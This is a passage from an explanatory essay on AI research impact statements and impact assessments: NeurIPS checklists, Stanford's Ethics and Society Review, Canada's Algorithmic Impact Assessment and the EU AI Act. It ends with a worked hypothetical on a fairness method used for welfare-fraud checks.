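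In 27 of the 300 statements, authors said their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 30 others, authors also called their work theoretical but described possible effects, such as better tools to stop people's online activity from leaking private information. So at least some theorists could make the forecasts that their colleagues called impossible, although nobody has checked whether those forecasts were any good.

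Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, about one paragraph. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis.

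About 10% of all papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for papers on theory, 2% for those on applications and 1% for those on the social aspects of machine learning. To see whether authors emphasized benefits over harms, Ashurst and colleagues counted words related to "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement, respectively. The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because an author who writes that a method could help doctors find tumours may not use any of the words on the list. But Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same emphasis when they read the statements.

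The authors forecasting effects on the world were also a narrow group. Two thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution and 13% had one at Google, while only three had an author at an African institution. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have reasons to stress minor risks over ones that threaten their employers. Because so many of the papers came from so few companies, this could affect much of the record.

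In 2021 the new organizers dropped the separate statement. Authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility, so NeurIPS gave them a checklist on responsible research, with one question about whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted toward the page limit, but authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements.

### The rules in 2026

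NeurIPS still requires authors to fill in the checklist, and under the 2025 instructions it rejected papers without one before review. NeurIPS's *2025 FAQ for Authors* (2025) explains that authors need not include a section called "broader impacts". The current question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" with a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers of papers on datasets and evaluation that "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors should generally be rewarded for being open about limitations and possible harm.

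Other conferences have similar rules. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main conferences on language technology, based its checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS and expects authors to discuss limitations and possible social effects. The International Conference on Machine Learning began to require an impact statement in 2024, but told authors that a stock sentence would often be enough. Authors who use it state, in part, that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

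Three recent papers give an idea of how authors use the NeurIPS checklist:

- *"No".* Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, developed a statistical test that researchers can stop as soon as they have enough evidence. They explained that they had briefly mentioned a benefit, making it harder for scientists to get misleading results by testing repeatedly, and had not addressed any negative effects.
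- *"N/A".* Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, developed a way to measure the hidden preference of neural networks for simple solutions. They acknowledged that it might speed up the development of AI and so share in the risks of AI, but replied that none of those risks were specific to their work.
- *"Yes".* Zuo, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *FormCoach*, developed a system that watches people exercise at home through a camera and corrects their technique. Their whole justification was "Broader impacts are discussed."

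Three papers are too few to show what is typical, but they show how little a one-word checklist answer reveals. A reader learns more from Xu and colleagues' "No" than from Zuo and colleagues' "Yes", even though bad advice from the exercise-coaching models that Zuo and colleagues tested could injure someone. In 74% of cases, the best of these models raised problems that the human expert had not mentioned. Zuo and colleagues write elsewhere that such feedback must stay accurate and safe, but their answer doesn't point to the relevant section, although the checklist instructions asked them to do so.

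Rudoler and colleagues answer "N/A", which according to the guidance means that the work has no effect on society, yet they list benefits and concede a risk. Their reason is sensible for a single paper, but if everyone whose work slightly speeds up AI gives the same reason, no one will discuss the risk that all their papers share.

NeurIPS's leniency has a good rationale. If answering "No" could get a paper rejected, more authors would presumably answer "Yes" with a token justification. But the leniency also gives authors little reason to assess social impact. The creators of a new fairness method could answer "No", explain that they had considered only accuracy and error rates, and still publish. That answer would be honest, but Carey and Wu ask for much more.

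### Does writing a statement change the research?

The 2020 requirement changed what authors put in their papers. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast the statements with an early version of Birhane's study, which found that open discussion of social benefits or harms was extremely rare. Because authors in 2020 had no choice, the large contrast shows only that they complied, and perhaps that they could name some harms when asked.

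It is unknown whether the NeurIPS requirement to write impact statements changed what research anyone did. NeurIPS announced it when many projects were already well advanced, and most authors seem to have written the statement after finishing the work, when they could add a warning but hardly choose a different method. Some of the researchers whom Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed said that thinking about impact was the most valuable part of the exercise. This is encouraging, but nobody has tracked what they worked on next. The requirement also lasted only one year in that form. Ashurst and colleagues point out that its effects are now harder to track, since authors may discuss harm anywhere in a paper.

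Nanayakkara and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and checking whether the concerns in one year's impact statements appear in the next year's work. Interviews would help, but the second test is less reliable because interest in a subject like privacy might have grown without any statements. An experiment would be more convincing. A conference or large laboratory could ask a random half of its new projects to write a statement at the start, and later compare the two halves for design changes, extra tests on small groups and abandoned plans.

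The old statements could also help test the argument's first premise. Researchers could check how many of the specific harms that authors predicted in 2020, such as automated calls replacing health workers, have happened since. They could then look at methods that did cause harm and check whether their authors had warned of it. If the forecasts were no better than guesses, there would be little point in asking the same people for more.

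Neither study would show whether marginalized groups are better off. A researcher might change a method after writing a statement and still misjudge how it affects a group, particularly if nobody from that group was involved. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a related warning from Metcalf and colleagues that such statements can become abstract discussions of effects that never occur if the people likely to be harmed are not involved.

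The timing of impact statements is easier to fix. Hecht advised authors to start them early, while they could still adapt the project. Funders can enforce this because they decide whether to support a project before the work begins, whereas conference reviewers receive only finished papers.

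## How an impact assessment is carried out

Stanford University has required such an assessment for certain grant programmes since 2020. Under its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), applicants get no money until they have worked out with a panel how to deal with the risks their research poses to society.

American universities already have ethics boards, but those boards protect only a study's participants. Under federal rules, they should leave aside what might happen in the long run when people apply a study's findings, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* explains. A team that builds a fraud detector from old records may have no participants, so a board would often decline to review the project.

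### Stanford's condition for funding

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process, which they designed:

1. Applicants attach a statement, usually a page or more. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain how the design of the project will reduce those risks. They also have to consider what happens if a company outside their control copies the work.
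2. The funder judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. The researchers receive the comments. Some have to reply, occasionally more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the funder takes the final decision.

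The panel began to require a plan for reducing risks because early applicants had named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals. The panel asked for replies from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and it supported every project. For 26 of the small projects, panellists raised risks the researchers had missed. The most common was harm to particular groups, which only seven of the researchers' own statements had mentioned. One large project planned to build AI tutors, and the panel worried that software rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more. The team promised to test the tutors with diverse groups and to work with experts on educational equity.

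Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. With so few answers, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, though six more expected the review to shape their projects later. One said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so it was too late to address them.

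These are researchers' own accounts, with no comparison group, and a few of them had applied to the programme because it included the review. Some of the promises were also weak. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. After two rounds of discussion, the panel accepted the team's promise to explain the privacy features in all its papers, although no employer has to read those papers.

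By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to the university's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and the exclusion of affected communities in 26%. These figures cover the risks that people named, and nobody has published a count of harms prevented. The panel still consisted of experts, although Bernstein and colleagues had called including community members an obvious next step.

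Few other American funders seem to impose anything similar. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) reviewed 407 federal funding notices that mentioned AI and found few AI-specific restrictions on recipients.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada makes government departments responsible for assessing the systems they use, whoever developed them, whereas a funder can review only the research it pays for. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers most federal institutions when they use software to make or support an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit. It doesn't bind cities or private companies. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they start designing a system and again before they launch it, and then publish the final results.

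In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about what it has done to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it takes 15% off its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system on one of four levels, with thresholds at roughly 25%, 50% and 75%.

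The level determines the department's duties. In the directive's April 2023 version, a person has to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV one.

Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that scored nothing for it could still earn the other 67 (87%) and get the deduction. If the system's risk score was 90 points (53%), the deduction would reduce it to 76.5 (45%) and move the system from Level III to Level II. Under the 2023 version, the system could then make decisions without a person, and the head of the department wouldn't have to approve it.

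Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes the system look safer.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes a completed assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews. The assessment begins with yes/no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", leaves no room to elaborate, and hardly discusses why the tool might do harm. Such a form is quick to fill in and easy to compare with others, but a reader can't tell how the department reached its answers.

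The published results may also mean little to the people a system affects. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the Canadian government's assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications by risk with applicants' posts on Reddit. The government emphasized transparency and limited impact, while applicants tried to work out from one another's cases how officials decide. Applicants also suffered from long, unexplained waits, a harm the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post on Reddit aren't typical of all applicants, but their posts are enough to show that the assessment was incomplete.

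Since November 2025 Canada has also published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that they described the technology but gave little information about the discretion and training of the staff who use it. The paper concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that a benefit claimant can learn that a system exists but not how to challenge it.

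### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act will require a similar exercise from many users of high-risk systems. Article 27 of the 2024 text covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. They must also explain who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify a national authority of the results. The article does not require them to consult the people affected.

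No one has to carry out these assessments yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer in a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules for uses such as welfare and hiring now apply from 2 December 2027. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) notes that the EU kept the assessments despite pressure to weaken or remove them. But organizations may now refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the material, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, worries that some will consider only privacy. They could then miss other harms, such as a welfare office wrongly accusing people of fraud.

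### What developers evaluate, and tools for foreseeing harm

A city that buys an AI system relies partly on the developer's own tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. On a scale from 0 to 3, they scored how much detail each report gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and the working conditions of people who label data. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64.

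That comparison is biased in the outsiders' favour, because the researchers searched for outside work that evaluated social impact but included developers' reports whether or not those reports evaluated it. The developers' low score is still striking. Only about 8% of their reports mentioned the labour of labelling data and moderating content, which outsiders can hardly investigate without the company's help.

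Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting on bias had declined. The average score fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, though it recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. An employee of one company told them that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The employee also said that companies run such evaluations when they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. This explanation fits the pattern, though Reuel and colleagues conducted only ten interviews. They also did not judge whether the tests were any good, so even a perfect score would mean only that a developer had described its tests in detail.

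Software can help researchers and developers think of harms earlier. In 2024 Zijie Wang and colleagues tested a tool called Farsight on 42 people who were building prototypes with language models. Farsight shows users news about related failures and suggests who might use the product, who else it might affect and how it could hurt them. After using it, the participants were better at identifying harms on their own. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents an AI prototype that points out ethical risks in plans for social science and humanities research. Its creators warn that it makes mistakes and may miss new kinds of problems, and that some users may take its report for a real ethics review. Researchers might also learn to avoid the words that trigger a warning.

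Such tools produce lists of possible harms, but somebody still has to find out which are likely and decide what to do about them.

### A fairness method for welfare-fraud checks

Researchers develop many fairness algorithms "without policy and societal contexts in mind," according to *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023). A hypothetical example shows what assessing such an algorithm would involve.

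A paper presents a method that equalizes false positive rates, and a city wants to use it in software that selects welfare recipients for fraud checks. The city has 10,000 recipients, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, and 2% of each group commit fraud. The city's present model flags 5% of honest people in A and 10% in B. The method can make the rates equal at either figure:

| | Honest people flagged in A | Honest people flagged in B | Total | Frauds caught, out of 200 |
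|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 392 | 196 | 588 | 150 |
| Equal at 5% | 392 | 98 | 490 | 144 |
| Equal at 10% | 784 | 196 | 980 | 166 |

The last column assumes that the model catches more of a group's fraud when it flags more of that group. Both equalized versions satisfy the metric, but the 10% version does so by levelling down, flagging another 392 honest people in A without reducing the number flagged in B.

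*Who is affected, and who chose the categories?* Suppose the researchers defined group B as everyone an old dataset records as born abroad. Mirsch and colleagues point out that outsiders impose some social categories on people, while other categories become part of people's own identity. Group B might contain two communities of 1,000 people each that have little in common. If the model flagged 2% of honest people in one and 8% in the other, the rate for B would still be 5%, but about 78 of the 98 false accusations would fall on the second community. The model also affects the children of the accused and people who are entitled to welfare but too frightened to apply.

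A good assessment would specify here that about 98 honest people born abroad will face a fraud check each year, and that most of them belong to one community. Nobody could check or act on a statement that the method "may affect vulnerable populations".

The harm a false accusation does depends on how the city handles it, so the researchers can't assess it alone. If an official phones each person first, most of the 490 lose half an hour and some sleep. If the city freezes a benefit of $1,000 a month for two months while it investigates, it withholds $980,000 from honest people under the 5% version and $1.96 million under the 10% version. It may repay them later, but they still have to pay rent in the meantime. Baumann cites a worse case, Australia's "robodebt" system, under which the government miscalculated how much welfare recipients had been overpaid and pursued them for the money.

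Assessors can go wrong here by calling all of these outcomes "errors". They would then have no reason to ask the city to check each case before stopping payments, even though those checks might help people more than equalizing the rates would.

The assessment also compares the model with what the city would do without it, and the result depends on the alternative. The model looks excellent compared with checking 500 people at random, which would mean investigating 490 honest people, as many as under the 5% version, and catching only 10 frauds instead of 144. Its advantage is less clear if the city's caseworkers already follow up tips, check 300 people a year and find 60 frauds. The model would then catch 84 more frauds than the caseworkers but investigate 250 more honest people, or about three for each extra fraud. Clearer forms might also prevent many of the overpayments.

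The mistake here is to choose the comparison that favors the project. A vendor would prefer a comparison with the random checks. The assessors should insist on comparing the project with what the city does now and with the best alternative it could afford, and should count the false accusations in each.

*Who was asked?* Welfare recipients may know things that change the calculation. Suppose they explain that the city sends letters in only one language and records anyone who doesn't reply as a fraudster. If this accounts for half of the 40 recorded frauds in B, the 24 "frauds" that the 5% version catches there would include about 12 honest people. The city would then be accusing 110 of the 1,980 honest people in B, or 5.6%. If the records for A are sound, the rates aren't equal after all, and no test on the city's own data would have revealed this.

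The assessors need to talk to people who have been through a fraud check, pay them for their time and record what changed as a result. The usual failures are to consult nobody or to hold a meeting only after the city has signed the contract. Consulting a national charity might not be enough either, unless its staff have seen the letters those people were sent.

The city should decide what would make it wrong to launch the system before it sees any results. It could agree not to launch if the method would raise the rate for either group, if payments would stop before a person had checked the case, or if a pilot found that the model flagged more than 7% of honest people in either community in group B. The pilot has to be large enough to test the last condition reliably, since with only 100 people from one community, a true rate of 5% could by chance look like 9%.

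Conditions are of little use if nobody can enforce them. An assessor who finds that the pilot has failed may be able only to add a warning to the file, while a manager with a budget to defend decides whether to continue. Stanford's funder and Canada's senior officials can refuse a project, and under the EU's rules the organization assesses itself. None of the three procedures lets the people affected refuse a project, and Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients couldn't refuse one either. The city in the example could give a committee that includes recipients a veto over the launch. The committee should also have to publish its reasons, because it might block a model that would have caught more fraud with fewer false accusations than the caseworkers.

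The researchers must separately decide what their paper should state or withhold, probably long before any city contacts them. They should report the rate and number of people flagged in each group, before and after applying their method, and warn that it can reach equality by accusing more people. They should also state that the method relies on accurate records of fraud, whom they consulted, and that they haven't tested it in a welfare office. If they can, they should set the software to block by default any change that raises a group's false positive rate.

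Keeping the method secret would protect few people, because other methods for equalizing error rates are already public. There are stronger reasons to withhold individual records and the trained model. Members of a small group may be easy to identify from the records, and another city might use the model without testing it on its own residents. But someone who appeals a fraud finding needs to know which facts led the model to flag her, so the researchers and the city should agree in advance to give her and her lawyer that information.

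The easiest mistake to make in the paper's abstract is to write that the method "eliminates the disparity". On the city's records, that would be true of both the version that accuses 490 honest people and the version that accuses 980, so readers could not tell from it how many honest people the method accuses.
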